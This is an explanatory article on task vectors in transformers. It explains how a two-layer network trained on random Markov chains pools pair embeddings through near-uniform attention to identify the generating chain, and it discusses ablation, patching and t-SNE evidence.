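# Task vectors in transformers: how an attention layer's average over a sequence encodes the task

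## Transformers, in-context learning and the idea of a task vector

A task vector is a list of numbers inside a neural network that carries information about which task the network is performing. The idea comes from research on transformers, the type of network behind large language models. A transformer that is given a few English words with their French translations, then a new English word, will often produce the right French word without any change to the network itself. Information about the task must therefore pass from the examples to the answer, and a task vector is one proposal for how this happens.

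Researchers have traced the task vector in some small transformers to one layer that averages features over the whole input sequence. Each feature varies from position to position, but its average settles near a value characteristic of the process that generated the sequence. Later layers use that average to make their predictions.

### Inside a transformer

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens. These are words or pieces of words in a language model, and often the numbered states of an artificial random process in small experimental networks. The first step, the embedding, replaces each token with a vector of fixed length. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) uses ten possible tokens and vectors of 64 numbers. At this stage, the vector at each position holds information only about the token at that position.

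A stack of layers then enriches these vectors. Each layer contains an attention block followed by a feedforward block, usually known as an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Neither block replaces the vector at a position; it adds its output to what is already there. In a two-layer network the vector at position $n$ therefore ends up as a plain sum:

$$x_n^{(2)} = x_n^{(0)} + \text{Att}_1 + \text{MLP}_1 + \text{Att}_2 + \text{MLP}_2$$

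where $x_n^{(0)}$ is the embedding. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and compare it to a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, but every block takes its input from it and adds its output back. After the last layer a linear map turns the vector into one score per possible next token, and a final normalisation turns the scores into probabilities. The vectors that arise during a run are activations (or hidden states, when one means the residual stream after a given layer). They change with every input, whereas the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed once training ends.

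The MLP multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. It can compute complicated functions of its input, but it works on each position separately, so only attention moves information between positions.

### Attention as an average

For each position $i$ an attention block computes three vectors from the residual stream: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at position $j$ gives a score $s_{ij}$, and the scores determine how much the value at $j$ contributes to the output at $i$:

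$$c_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{j' \le i} e^{s_{ij'}}}$$

The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ are positive and add up to one, so the output is a weighted average of value vectors. (The restriction to $j \le i$ keeps a network that predicts the next token from looking ahead.)

If one score far exceeds the others, nearly all the weight falls on one position and the block in effect copies its value. If all the scores are equal, the exponentials cancel, every weight becomes $1/i$, and what remains is the ordinary mean:

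$$c_i = \frac{1}{i}\sum_{j \le i} v_j$$

In *The Transformer Cookbook*, a collection of hand-built transformer constructions, Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025) obtain equal attention weights by setting the query and key matrices to zero, which makes every score zero. Training seldom produces exactly equal weights, so we need a way to measure how close a trained layer comes. Gibson and colleagues take the entropy of the weights, $H = -\sum_j \alpha_{ij} \log \alpha_{ij}$, and compute $e^H$, which they interpret as the effective number of positions that contribute. This number is 256 when the weights are equal over 256 positions, and 1 when all the weight is on one position. When $e^H$ is close to the sequence length, they treat the layer as an average.

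A plain mean of the value vectors doesn't depend on their order. Any information about order that later layers need must therefore already be in the individual vectors, for example because an earlier layer has combined each token with the one before it.

### Markov chains and their statistics

How much order matters is easiest to see with a Markov chain, a random process that moves between a fixed set of states, with the probability of the next state depending only on the current one. A transition matrix $T$ lists these probabilities. In the convention of Gibson and colleagues, the entry $T_{\tau\mu}$ is the probability of moving from state $\mu$ to state $\tau$, so each column adds up to one. Here are two chains on the states A and B:

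$$T^{\text{sticky}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad T^{\text{flipping}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The sticky chain stays in the same state nine times out of ten and produces long runs, such as AAAAAABBBBBBBAAA. The flipping chain switches states nine times out of ten and produces sequences such as ABABABBABABA.

One-point statistics record how often each state occurs. They can't be used to tell these two chains apart, because both spend half their time in A and half in B. Two-point statistics record how often each ordered pair of neighbouring states occurs, and these differ between the chains. AA and BB each make up 45% of neighbouring pairs in the sticky chain, but only 5% in the flipping chain. Statistics of longer stretches would not improve predictions, because the next state of a Markov chain depends only on the current one.

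Now suppose a network computes a simple feature at each position: +1 if the current state equals the previous one, −1 if it differs. Either chain can produce either value at any position, so one value is weak evidence of which chain produced it. The average over the sequence tends to 0.8 for the sticky chain and −0.8 for the flipping chain. Over 100 pairs its typical error is only 0.06, so confusing the two chains at that length is practically impossible. Gibson and colleagues likewise explain that, in their trained network, features that depend on neighbouring states fluctuate strongly along the sequence, while their average over a long sequence concentrates on a vector fixed by the chain's two-point statistics.

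### Tasks as hidden variables

In-context learning is a trained network's ability to adapt to a rule or a source of data from the input alone, without any change to its weights. A network does a modest form of this when it receives a sequence from one of the two chains, identifies which one, and predicts accordingly.

Statisticians have a natural description of this. Treat the task, meaning the hidden process or rule that generated the sequence, as a variable $z$ that nobody shows to the network. If there are $K$ possible tasks, with probabilities $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_K$ before any data arrive, Bayes' rule gives the probability of task $k$ after a sequence $s$:

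$$P(z = k \mid s) = \frac{\pi_k\, p_k(s)}{\sum_{j} \pi_j\, p_j(s)}$$

Here $p_k(s)$ is the probability that task $k$ would have generated $s$, and the left-hand side is the posterior probability of the task. For example, the sequence AAABB contains three stays and one switch. The sticky chain produces these transitions with probability $0.9^3 \times 0.1 = 0.0729$, and the flipping chain with probability $0.1^3 \times 0.9 = 0.0009$. The ratio is 81 to 1, so if both chains were equally likely beforehand, the posterior probability of the sticky chain is about 98.8% after five states. The best prediction weights each chain's prediction by its posterior probability, which puts the probability of another B at about 0.89.

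*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) applied this view to language models, with a concept shared by all the examples in a prompt as the hidden variable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, calls this "amortized" Bayesian inference because the network learns the inference rule once, during training, and then reuses it on every new input. Training produces such a rule because a predictor that minimises the average loss over many tasks must approximate the posterior mixture, even if nobody designed it to follow Bayes' rule. The book also notes that such a network can be very efficient on familiar families of tasks but inherits the assumptions in its training data.

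This argument shows what a well-trained network should predict, but not whether its activations contain posterior probabilities or anything like them. Testing that requires knowing the hidden variable, which nobody knows for natural text. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) lists the lack of knowledge of this variable, and of control over it, as a major challenge. Artificial data avoids this problem because an experimenter who built the $K$ chains knows which one produced each sequence, can compute the exact posterior, and can compare both with what happens inside the network.

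### Where the name comes from

The term in its present sense goes back to Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*. Their standard prompt looks like "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", where the right continuation is "Yellow". They proposed that a language model handles it in two stages. The first compresses the examples $S$ into a single vector $\mathcal{A}(S)$ that does not depend on the query $x$ (the word "Corn"). The second applies the rule in that vector to the query without going back to the examples. If $T$ stands for the whole network, the claim is

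$$T([S, x]) = f(x;\, \mathcal{A}(S))$$

The transformer architecture does not force a model to summarize the examples in a task vector before applying it to the query, because attention gives every layer access to both. A transformer can also learn in context with no summary of the task at all, for instance through an induction head, a circuit that finds earlier occurrences of the current token and copies what came next. Experiments by Hendel et al. on open language models supported the two-stage picture but did not explain how the network forms the vector or how it uses it.

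In 2026, Gibson and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet found a circuit in large language models that does this, which is a good reason to look for one in networks small enough to reverse-engineer.

Hendel and colleagues borrowed the name "task vector" from *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022), where it means the weights of a network after further training on a task, minus its weights before. Adding or subtracting this difference edits the network itself. When Ilharco and colleagues trained the language model GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting difference from the original weights, the share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%. Recent papers still use the term this way, for example *Escaping Optimization Stagnation* (2025), so a search for "task vector" turns up two largely separate literatures. A task vector in Hendel and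 colleagues' sense is a vector of activations that arises only while the network processes a particular sequence, whereas a difference of weights exists before the network receives any input.

### Two kinds of average

Even among activations the name covers two different objects, and both are averages, which makes them easy to mix up.

An attention layer with nearly equal weights averages features over the positions of one sequence. This average is the pooled task vector, $\varphi$. The network computes a new $\varphi$ for each sequence, and later layers can use it.

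The other average runs over many sequences. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, define the task vector of task $k$ as the mean hidden state over sequences from that task, minus the mean over all tasks, in the limit of long sequences:

$$\theta_k = \lim_{t \to \infty} \big( \mathbb{E}[h_t \mid z = k] - \mathbb{E}[h_t] \big)$$

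This is the task mean, $\theta$, which Yan and colleagues estimate from 1,024 sequences per task. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) also average over inputs. They take the mean output of each selected attention head (one of the parallel units of an attention block) over many prompts for one task, then add up these means.

After ten pairs, one sequence from the sticky chain may give a pooled value of 0.6 and another 1.0, depending on how many switches occurred. The mean over thousands of such sequences is 0.8, which is the task mean. The flipping chain's task mean is −0.8, so the overall mean is zero. As sequences grow longer, each sequence's pooled value gets closer to its task mean.

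Researchers compute task means after running the network, which processes one sequence at a time and never computes them itself. They can do this at any layer of any network, including one whose attention copies single positions instead of averaging over them. Well-separated task means therefore show that activations differ between tasks, but they are not evidence that an attention layer produced the difference by averaging over positions.

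### Tools for examining activations

Researchers often use a linear probe to find out what a vector contains. They record activations on many sequences and train a linear map to recover a known quantity from them, such as the identity of the chain. If the map also works on new sequences, the activations hold that quantity in an easily accessible form, but the network may not use it.

Patching tests whether a model uses the information in an activation. The experimenter records an activation in one run, substitutes it for the corresponding activation in another run, and observes how the output changes. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) uses this test to define a function vector as an internal vector that, when moved from one context into another, makes the response to a new query follow the first context.

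The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log (p_i / q_i)$, is the usual measure of how far apart two output probability distributions are. It is zero only when the distributions are identical. The order of the distributions matters. For $p = (0.9, 0.1)$ and $q = (0.5, 0.5)$, using natural logarithms, $D(p \,\|\, q)$ is about 0.37 and $D(q \,\|\, p)$ is about 0.51.

Finally, t-SNE plots high-dimensional vectors as points on a plane so that close neighbours tend to stay close. Hendel and colleagues and Gibson and colleagues both use it to show that task vectors from the same task cluster together. The sizes of the clusters and the distances between them mean little, and even clearly separated clusters need support from a probe or a patching experiment.

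## A two-layer transformer trained on Markov chains: how an average comes to identify the chain

Gibson and colleagues found their pooled task vector in a two-layer transformer trained on sequences from $K$ random Markov chains. The sequences are not labeled by chain, but when $K$ is small, the trained network predicts nearly as well as an ideal observer who knows all $K$ chains and only has to infer which one generated the sequence. The network is small enough that the researchers could trace how it does this, block by block.

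### The chains and the network

Each chain has ten states, so its transition matrix has ten columns of ten probabilities. Gibson and colleagues draw each column independently from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over lists of positive numbers that add up to one. They set its concentration parameter to 1, which makes every such list equally likely, as *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024) notes for its own Markov chains. The resulting columns are quite uneven, with the largest probability in a column averaging 0.29 and the smallest 0.01.

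The $K$ matrices then stay fixed throughout training. For each training sequence, the researchers pick one matrix at random, draw the first state from that chain's stationary distribution (the long-run share of time the chain spends in each state), and run the chain for up to 256 states. The network predicts the next state at every position. Its loss at a position is $-\log$ of the probability it gave to the state that came next, and training lowers the average of this loss. Every sequence is newly sampled, so the network can't memorize sequences, but it can learn the $K$ matrices. To test the network on unfamiliar chains, the researchers draw new matrices from the same Dirichlet distribution.

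Chains like these are hard to predict even with full knowledge of the transition matrix. A uniform guess over ten states has a loss of 2.30 (in natural logarithms), and a predictor that knows the chain exactly still has a loss of about 1.93. Strategies that beat uniform guessing can therefore differ in loss by at most about 0.37.

The set-up comes from Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of 512 states from between 4 and 2,048 random chains, also with ten states each. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* uses random matrices without a fixed list of training chains to memorise. Its theoretical analysis uses chains with two states and one random probability of staying in each. The sticky and flipping chains introduced earlier, which stay put with probability 0.9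 and 0.1, belong to this family.

Gibson and colleagues' network has a 64-dimensional residual stream and 256 hidden units in each MLP. Layer normalisation shifts and rescales the residual vector before it enters a block, so that its entries have mean zero and variance one. A rotary position encoding rotates queries and keys by angles that grow with position, which lets an attention score depend on the distance between two positions. Training runs for up to a million steps with 128 sequences per step, and $K$ ranges from 8 to 1,024 in powers of two.

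### Four reference predictors

Knowing what an ideal predictor would do with the same data helps in understanding the network. Gibson and colleagues compare the network with four predictors that all follow Bayes' rule but differ in which chains their priors include and whether they use the order of the states.

A memorising predictor knows the $K$ training matrices. It works out how probable each one is given the sequence, then mixes their predictions in those proportions. If $\mu$ is the current state and $\tau$ a candidate for the next one, the two-point version gives

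$$\hat\pi^{\text{mem}}(\tau \mid \mu) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, T^{(k)}_{\tau\mu}, \qquad w_k = \frac{p^{(k)}_{s_1}\prod_{i=2}^{n} T^{(k)}_{s_i s_{i-1}}}{\sum_{j} p^{(j)}_{s_1}\prod_{i=2}^{n} T^{(j)}_{s_i s_{i-1}}}$$

Here $p^{(k)}$ is the stationary distribution of chain $k$, and the product runs over all transitions in the sequence so far. The weight $w_k$ is the posterior probability of chain $k$.

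A generalising predictor has no list of chains. It assumes only that the matrix came from the Dirichlet distribution, and under that assumption Bayes' rule reduces to counting:

$$\hat\pi^{\text{gen}}(\tau \mid \mu) = \frac{m_{\tau\mu} + 1}{n_\mu + 10}$$

where $m_{\tau\mu}$ is the number of times $\tau$ has followed $\mu$ so far and $n_\mu$ is the total number of transitions out of $\mu$. The added 1 and 10 pull the estimate towards 1/10 while the counts are small. Near the end of a sequence of 256 states, a state has typically occurred about 26 times. If $\tau$ followed it in 6 of those cases, the prediction is 7/36, or 0.19.

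The one-point versions ignore the order of the states. The memorising version scores each chain by how well its stationary distribution fits the states in the sequence, but still uses that chain's stored column for the current state. The generalising version outputs $(n_\tau + 1)/(n + 10)$ for state $\tau$, where $n_\tau$ is the number of times $\tau$ occurs among the $n$ states. This formula is an approximation, because the exact distribution of random matrices' stationary distributions is unknown.

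The sequence AAABB is enough to distinguish the four. Suppose the training set consists of the sticky chain and the flipping chain. There are two states, so the constant 10 in the counting formulas becomes 2. If the sticky chain produced the sequence, the correct probability that the next state is B is 0.9.

| Predictor | Calculation | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising, two-point | odds of 81 to 1 for the sticky chain | 0.89 |
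| Generalising, two-point | one transition out of B, which led to B: (1 + 1)/(1 + 2) | 0.67 |
| Memorising, one-point | both chains spend half their time in B, so they remain equally likely | 0.50 |
| Generalising, one-point | two B among five states: (2 + 1)/(5 + 2) | 0.43 |

The two-point memorising predictor performs best because only two chains are possible and it has both stored. On a long sequence from a third chain, such as one that stays in the same state half the time, it would usually assign almost all the probability to one of its two chains and predict about 0.9 or 0.1. The two-point counts would approach the correct 0.5.

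Memorising has a larger advantage with ten states, because a matrix then has 90 free numbers (nine per column) and 256 transitions are too few to estimate them well. Gibson and colleagues calculated the losses for 128 training chains. The two-point memorising predictor approaches its best performance with a sequence of about 100 states, whereas the two-point generalising predictor needs about 10,000 to perform comparably. The one-point memorising predictor needs about 1,000.

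A rough calculation makes the figures for the memorising predictors plausible. For two random matrices of this kind, each transition adds on average about 0.9 to the logarithm of the probability ratio in favour of the true chain. Ten transitions therefore favour the true chain over a given alternative by a factor of several thousand, though some of the 127 other chains resemble it and take longer to rule out. State frequencies add only about a tenth as much per state, because they differ little between random ten-state chains, in which a state's long-run share is typically between 7% and 13%.

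Park and colleagues introduced these four strategies, calling memorising "retrieval" and generalising "inference", and pointed out that both are Bayesian and differ only in their prior. They found that a weighted mixture of the four reproduces a trained network's predictions almost exactly. Gibson and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the network and each predictor, half on training chains and half on new ones. They found that the network stays close to one of the four at nearly every $K$ and stage of training, and that which one depends on $K$ and on how long training has run. With 32 chains, the network ends up close to the two-point memorising predictor, and they traced the circuit that produces this behaviour.

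### The memorising circuit, step by step

Two-point memorisation needs three things: the pairs of neighbouring states, some way to pool the evidence from all of them, and the current state, which determines the relevant column of the matrix. The circuit handles them in this order:

1. The first attention layer puts nearly all its weight on the previous position and adds a transformed copy of the previous state's vector to the residual stream. The vector at position $i$ now contains both $s_{i-1}$ and $s_i$.
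2. The first MLP turns this combination into a pair embedding $\lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i)$. Ten states form 100 ordered pairs, so the result amounts to a lookup table with 100 entries of 64 numbers each.
3. The second attention layer spreads its weight almost evenly over the sequence, so it averages the pair embeddings into the pooled task vector $\varphi_n$.
4. The second MLP combines $\varphi_n$ with the current state, and a final linear map turns its output into scores for the ten possible next states.

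In the formula with which Gibson and colleagues summarise the circuit, written here for the $n-1$ transitions among $n$ states,

$$\hat\pi_n = \psi(s_n, \varphi_n), \qquad \varphi_n = \frac{\lambda(s_1, s_2) + \lambda(s_2, s_3) + \dots + \lambda(s_{n-1}, s_n)}{n-1}$$

the function $\lambda$ is the encoder, the average is the pooling step, and $\psi$ is the decoder. They call the whole circuit a task recognition head.

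The decoder stores most of what the model has to memorise. The pooled vector indicates which chain is running, but it doesn't have to contain that chain's transition probabilities, because the second MLP can store them in its weights. For 32 chains, that means 32 × 90 = 2,880 probabilities in an MLP with about 33,000 weights. The second MLP gets the current state directly from the first MLP's output at the current position. This output is a pair embedding, the same kind of vector that the second attention layer averages over all positions to identify the chain.

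The attention weights are consistent with this account. The researchers measured the average weight on the previous position, which is 1 for a layer that attends to nothing else and of order $1/N$ for a layer with no such preference. In their trained networks, it was large only in the first layer. The effective number of positions attended to in the second layer was close to the full sequence length. They also trained a single-layer network, which never reached either of the two-point predictors. This is expected because one attention layer can fetch the previous state or average over the sequence, but it can't fetch the previous state at each position and then average the results.

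*Deep Sets* (2017) had already proposed this general plan for inputs whose order is irrelevant. Its architecture transforms each item separately, adds up the results, and processes the sum with another network. The addition is built into that architecture, whereas the second attention layer in the transformer of Gibson and colleagues could have learned to pick out particular positions, but learned near-equal weights when trained on a small set of chains. The transformer also averages over pairs of neighbouring states instead of single states, so the average keeps the information about order that matters for a Markov chain.

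A simpler form of the circuit appears in networks that match the one-point memorising predictor, where the first attention layer itself averages over single states and the two MLPs together turn this average and the current state into a prediction. In networks that match the one-point generalising predictor, the first layer averages the states and its MLP converts the average alone into a prediction, which is therefore the same whichever state came last. Networks that match the two-point generalising predictor rely on an induction head, a competing circuit whose second attention layer concentrates on selected positions.

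### Finding the circuit by cutting connections

Attention weights show where a block gets its input from, but not which vectors in the residual stream later blocks rely on. To find out, Gibson and colleagues cut the connections between blocks one at a time.

A connection here is one term in the sum that enters a block. The final linear map has five, because its input is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of two attention blocks and two MLPs. The whole network has 15. The researchers then treated queries and keys as separate destinations and split the output of the second attention layer into three parts, according to whether the averaged content came from the state embeddings, the first attention layer or the first MLP. This raised the count to 23.

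They ran the network on 512 sequences and recorded the vector on every connection. Then they ran it again on the same sequences, but replaced the vector on one connection with its mean over all 512, while other blocks still received the original vector. Using the mean removes the differences between sequences but keeps the receiving block's input similar to its inputs in training. They measured the connection's importance by the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions. Every connection with a normalised importance above 0.25 went into a provisional circuit.

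Cutting connections one at a time can miss important ones, because if two carry the same information, the network can do without either and both look unimportant. The researchers therefore cut everything outside the provisional circuit at once and measured how much the predictions changed. They also tried adding and removing individual connections around this circuit. For two-point memorisation, the only correction was to drop the direct connection from the current state's embedding to the final linear map. In the 32-chain network, the remaining circuit reproduced the full network's predictions reasonably well. Removing any of its connections made the match worse, and adding another improved it little.

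At $K = 64$ and $K = 128$, the small circuit reproduces the network's predictions poorly, and recovering the original performance takes many more connections, each of which helps only a little. Gibson and colleagues argue that the network still encodes, averages and decodes, but with additional dependencies between blocks, and they note that patching $\varphi$ still has the expected effect. They attribute the complication to networks above the lower of two thresholds in $K$. But they estimate that threshold at about 94 chains, and the network with 64 chains also needs the extra connections, so their cause remains unclear. The four steps account almost completely for the network with 32 chains, but for 64 and 128 they describe only the main route of the computation and leave part of it unexplained.

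### Why the pair embedding must be nonlinear

It may seem that the first MLP is dispensable. After the first attention layer, each position already contains the current and the previous state, and the second attention layer could average those vectors directly. Gibson and colleagues show why this fails. Write each state as a one-hot vector $x_i$, with a 1 in the place of the state that occurred and 0 elsewhere. Any linear embedding of a pair has the form $A x_{i-1} + B x_i$ for some matrices $A$ and $B$, and its average is

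$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left(A x_{i-1} + B x_i\right) = A\,\overline{x}_{\text{prev}} + B\,\overline{x}_{\text{curr}}$$

Each of the two means on the right is a list of state frequencies, and the two lists differ only because of the first and last states of the sequence. Every position contained information about which state followed which, but averaging removes it.

The sticky and flipping chains, for example, have identical state frequencies, so the average of a linear embedding tends to the same vector for both, whatever $A$ and $B$ are. Longer sequences don't help distinguish them.

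What is missing is a feature that depends on the two states jointly, such as the earlier one with +1 for a stay and −1 for a switch. Code A as $a = -1$ and B as $a = +1$, and let $a'$ be the previous state in the same code. That feature is then the product $a a'$. No linear function of $a$ and $a'$ equals this product, but an MLP with two hidden units can compute it:

$$a a' = \max(0,\, a + a') + \max(0,\, -a - a') - 1$$

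If the states agree, one of the two maxima is 2 and the other is 0, which gives +1. If they differ, both maxima are 0, which gives −1. The MLPs in this transformer use GELU, a smooth version of $\max(0, x)$. With only two states, $a a'$ is the only joint feature, because any function of a pair is a linear embedding plus some multiple of $a a'$.

With ten states, the average of a linear embedding retains some information about the chain, because random chains differ somewhat in their state frequencies. A transition matrix has 90 free numbers, and this average can retain the nine that determine the stationary distribution. The other 81 describe how the next state depends on the current one, and only a nonlinear embedding can preserve them in the average.

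This argument leaves out layer normalisation, which divides each vector by its own standard deviation before the second attention layer averages. That divisor may differ between pairs, so a trace of two-point information could in principle survive without an MLP. The trace vanishes if the divisor is the same for all 100 pairs, which is roughly true when the states have embeddings of similar length and the two states of a pair occupy separate directions. The 32-chain network doesn't depend on this trace, since the ablations showed that the important content of the average comes from the first MLP.

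### Why the average settles while the features fluctuate

How fast the average of the pair embeddings settles follows from the pair counts. Collect the 100 pair embeddings as the columns of a matrix $\Lambda$. Let $r^{(k)}$ be the list of pair probabilities for chain $k$, with entry $p^{(k)}_\mu T^{(k)}_{\tau\mu}$ for the pair $\mu \to \tau$, and let $m$ be the list of pair counts in a sequence with $N$ transitions. Then

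$$\varphi = \frac{1}{N}\Lambda m$$

The expected count of each pair is $N$ times its probability, so the mean over sequences from chain $k$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[\varphi \mid k] = \Lambda r^{(k)}$$

This doesn't depend on $N$. For the spread, Gibson and colleagues treat the $N$ pairs as independent draws from $r^{(k)}$. Counts of independent draws follow a multinomial distribution, whose covariance matrix is $N(\text{diag}(r) - r r^\top)$, where $\text{diag}(r)$ has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The factor $1/N$ in front of $\Lambda m$ enters the covariance twice, and one of the two cancels against the $N$:

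$$\text{Cov}(\varphi \mid k) = \frac{1}{N}\,\Lambda\left(\text{diag}(r^{(k)}) - r^{(k)} r^{(k)\top}\right)\Lambda^\top$$

The right-hand side is the covariance of a single pair embedding, divided by $N$ because $\varphi$ averages over $N$ pairs. The typical distance between $\varphi$ and its mean therefore falls as $1/\sqrt{N}$. After 256 transitions, this distance is one sixteenth of what it was after one. The distances between the means of different chains stay the same, so the chains become easier to tell apart as $N$ grows.

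For the two-state chains and the feature $a a'$, the embedding matrix has a single row, $(1, -1, -1, 1)$, for the pairs AA, AB, BA and BB. The formula for the mean gives 0.8 for the sticky chain and −0.8 for the flipping chain. In both chains, a single value has variance $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$ and standard deviation 0.6. The standard deviation of an average over $N$ transitions is $0.6/\sqrt{N}$, which is 0.19 for 10 transitions and 0.06 for 100. A sequence from the sticky chain has a negative average only if it switches more often than it stays, which happens in about one in 6,800 sequences even with only 10 transitions.

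The pairs are not actually independent, because neighbouring pairs overlap. If one pair is A → B, the next must start with B. For a chain that gradually forgets its past, the covariance still shrinks as $1/N$, but the constant in front can change a lot. For example, suppose we average the sticky chain's state, coded as ±1, instead of the product. Two states $d$ steps apart have a correlation of $0.8^d$, and together these correlations make the variance of the average about nine times larger. After 100 steps its standard deviation is about 0.3, where the independence formula gives 0.1. For the product $a a'$ the formula is exact, because the chance of staying is the same in both states of these symmetric chains, which makes each stay or switch independent of the previous ones.

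For random ten-state chains, the size of the error depends on how quickly correlations decay, which the eigenvalues of the transition matrix determine. One eigenvalue is always 1, and the sizes of the others give the factors by which correlations shrink at each step. Bordenave, Caputo and Chafaï (2008), in *Circular Law Theorem for Random Markov Matrices*, studied the eigenvalues of large random matrices of this type. For the Dirichlet distribution used here, their theorem implies that nearly all eigenvalues of a chain with $n$ states have a size of at most about $1/\sqrt{n}$ once $n$ is large. Ten is not large, but the formula gives a rough estimate of 0.32, which would reduce a correlation to about 3% within three steps. A feature whose correlations decay at that rate has a standard deviation about 1.4 times the value from the independence formula. The approximation is therefore tolerable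 for estimating how well $\varphi$ separates the chains, which is what Gibson and colleagues use it for, but it would be poor for chains as slow to change state as the two-state example.

### From an average to posterior odds

So far, the average identifies the chain only by ending up near a value characteristic of that chain. The memorising predictor needs the posterior probability of each chain at every point in the sequence, and an average can supply that too. The derivation below shows how the architecture could do this, but does not establish what the trained network actually computes.

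The probability of a sequence under chain $k$ is a product over transitions, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log P(S_n \mid k) = \log p^{(k)}_{s_1} + \sum_{i=2}^{n} \log T^{(k)}_{s_i s_{i-1}}$$

Each term in the sum depends on a single pair. Suppose the encoder assigns to the pair $\mu \to \tau$ a vector with $K$ components, the $k$-th of which is $\log T^{(k)}_{\tau\mu}$. The pooling step averages these vectors over the $n-1$ transitions. Multiplying component $k$ of the average, $\varphi_k$, by $n-1$ gives back the sum, and if all chains were equally likely beforehand, the posterior odds between chains $j$ and $k$ are

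$$\frac{P(z = j \mid S_n)}{P(z = k \mid S_n)} = \frac{p^{(j)}_{s_1}}{p^{(k)}_{s_1}}\, \exp\!\big[(n-1)(\varphi_j - \varphi_k)\big]$$

The factor in front comes from the first state and soon stops mattering. A decoder that exponentiates the scores, normalises them and uses them to mix the stored columns for the current state would then be the two-point memorising predictor.

With two chains, the average of $a a'$ is enough to tell them apart and, given the number of transitions, to compute how certain to be. A stay has probability 0.9 under the sticky chain and 0.1 under the flipping chain, so it adds $\log 9 \approx 2.2$ to the log-odds for the sticky chain, and a switch subtracts the same amount. The log-odds are therefore 2.2 times the number of transitions times the average of $a a'$. In AAABB, three stays and one switch give an average of 0.5, so the log-odds are 2.2 × 4 × 0.5 = 4.4,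 which corresponds to the odds of 81 to 1 in the table.

The factor $n-1$ causes a problem because an exact average discards the length of the sequence, and the decoder $\psi(s_n, \varphi_n)$ in the summary formula receives only the average and the current state. The sequences AA and AAAAAAAA both have an average of +1. After one stay, the odds for the sticky chain are 9 to 1, and the ideal probability of another A is 0.82. After seven stays, the odds are almost 5 million to 1, and the ideal probability is 0.90. The decoder has to output the same probability in both cases. *Deep Sets* avoids this problem by adding up the items without dividing by their number.

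The loss is probably small for the transformer. Evidence accumulates quickly, so the length matters mainly in the first few positions of a sequence that can be 256 states long. The trained network's attention weights are also only approximately equal, and small departures from an exact average could carry some information about length.

In the networks with few chains, $\varphi$ is large enough to hold the log-likelihood scores. The posterior depends only on differences between the $K$ scores, so 32 chains require 31 numbers, which fit easily into a vector of 64. But $\varphi$ could instead record pair frequencies, since every score is a weighted sum of them, apart from the contribution of the first state. If it recorded them in enough detail, a capable decoder could use them just as well. Both possibilities fit the traced circuit, because the ablations show which blocks the information passes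 through but not what form it takes.

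## Four tests of what the averaged vector contains

Gibson and colleagues examined $\varphi$ in four ways. They plotted it, patched it from one sequence into another, estimated how much information it carries about the chain, and trained linear decoders on it. The patching experiment is the strongest evidence that the network uses $\varphi$ to identify the chain. The circuit analysis did not settle whether $\varphi$ holds something like a posterior over the training chains or a record of pair frequencies, and only the decoders bear on that question.

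### Clusters in a t-SNE plot

To make the plots, the researchers ran the network on many sequences, recorded the second attention layer's output at the last position of each, and projected these vectors onto a plane with t-SNE. In the 64-chain network, the vectors formed diffuse clouds early in training and later formed well-separated, chain-specific clusters. Networks with up to 128 chains formed such clusters.

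How much this shows depends on how t-SNE works. For each vector $x_i$ it turns the distances to all other vectors into probabilities:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\|x_i - x_j\|^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{l \neq i} \exp(-\|x_i - x_l\|^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}$$

The width $\sigma_i$ varies by point so that all points have about the same effective number of neighbours. The algorithm then moves points on the plane until the corresponding probabilities, computed from distances there, match the original ones as closely as it can get them. It doesn't use the chain labels, so if the clusters line up with the chains, a vector's nearest neighbours mostly come from its own chain.

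The formula also shows why the gaps between clusters mean little. Adding the same constant $C$ to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by $e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}$, which cancels, so the plot stays the same. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) uses this to show that any clustered t-SNE plot could come from strongly separated data or from data with almost no separation. The paper measures separation with the silhouette score, $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, where $a$ is a point's average distance to the rest of its own cluster and $b$ is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. With $a = 1$ and $b = 3$, the score is 0.67. Adding 100 to all squared distances gives $a = 10.05$ and $b = 10.44$, which lowers the score to 0.04 without changing the plot.

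The theorem allows a dataset of $n$ points to have up to $n - 1$ dimensions. $\varphi$ has only 64 dimensions, so the most extreme cases may not arise with thousands of sequences. But noise spread over many directions has a milder version of the same effect, because it adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance. Bergam and colleagues also show that t-SNE can't depict extreme outliers and that in practice it often absorbs them into a cluster. A sequence whose $\varphi$ lies far from every chain's mean could therefore look ordinary in the plot.

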